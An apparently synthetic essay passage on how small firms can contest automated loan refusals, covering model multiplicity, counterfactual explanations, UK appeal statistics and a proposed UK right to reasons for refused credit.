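Equally good models can disagree about the same applicant. Suppose the bakery's owner has never paid a card bill late. The bank's tree gives the bakery a 12% risk and refuses it, but the almost equally good tree that starts with card payments gives it a 2% risk and approves it. Now suppose the bank picked its model at random from 100 good ones, of which 70 refuse the bakery and 30 approve it. Only one decision can be right on the evidence, so either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, and the bank had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one.

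A declined applicant may point to facts the model never considered, such as a broken oven. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model given more facts makes no more errors on average than an ideal model given fewer, so the lender should in principle listen.

The first of these is the strongest, and it suggests the best reply to the paper. A letter that states the reason and the firm's figure, such as "14 overdrawn days", is an explanation, and it leads the owner directly to evidence that should overturn the refusal. The paper's negative result applies to explanations that describe only how the model behaves.

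The other two are better grounds for a second look than for a reversal. If 70 of 100 good models reject the bakery's application, refusing is still the bank's best guess. The proof assumes that the lender uses new facts as well as possible, but real applicants mention facts that help their case, such as the broken oven, and leave out facts that hurt it, such as the lost customer, so a loan officer has to allow for this.

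Lenders would object that they would have to train many models, answer every submission, and risk exposing their model to people who query it. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that a lender who can't support a proper challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. They add that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to this evidence. Those rights would help only sole traders and other individuals, so a company would have to rely on the lender's goodwill.

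*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) examines which kinds of error counterfactuals help to detect, and outlines a system in which applicants can test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. This resembles the model access that Freiesleben and colleagues want. The cap on tests matters less than it seems when the model is simple. The bakery's owner could find the limit of 10 overdrawn days with four tests, each answered yes or no.

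### What small firms do after a refusal

In the UK in 2011–12, appeals reversed about 860 of 114,000 refusals, less than 1%, because firms appealed so few. If the rest had been reviewed and even one in ten reversed, about 11,000 more firms would have benefited.

A successful appeal doesn't show that the stated reason helped, because the firm may have supplied new facts or a second person may have judged the case differently. Appeals succeeded most often for sums below £5,000, where banks were probably most likely to have relied on a score. This may be because human reviewers notice things a model misses, or because banks concede more readily when little money is at stake.

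The reasons that firms report suggest that an explanation can also help an owner decide whether to apply elsewhere. In the Irish surveys, about half of the stated reasons concerned the bank's own policy. Everything in such a firm's accounts would have a responsiveness score of zero, but the reason is still useful because the owner knows to try another bank at once. A bakery declined because of 14 overdrawn days might do better to wait, since many lenders look at overdrafts.

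None of this helps a firm that doesn't know of its right to ask, like the small firms in the European Commission's study.

Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes a UK "right to reasons" for refused credit, based on the US model, that would apply whether a person or a computer made the decision. It argues that this duty would also discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain their decisions. This is a good answer to critics who judge explanations only by what applicants do with them, though the effect will be weak if lenders expect nobody to check the reasons. The proposal concerns consumers, but it doesn't depend on data protection law, so Parliament could extend it to companies, which can currently ask only for an explanation of their rating.
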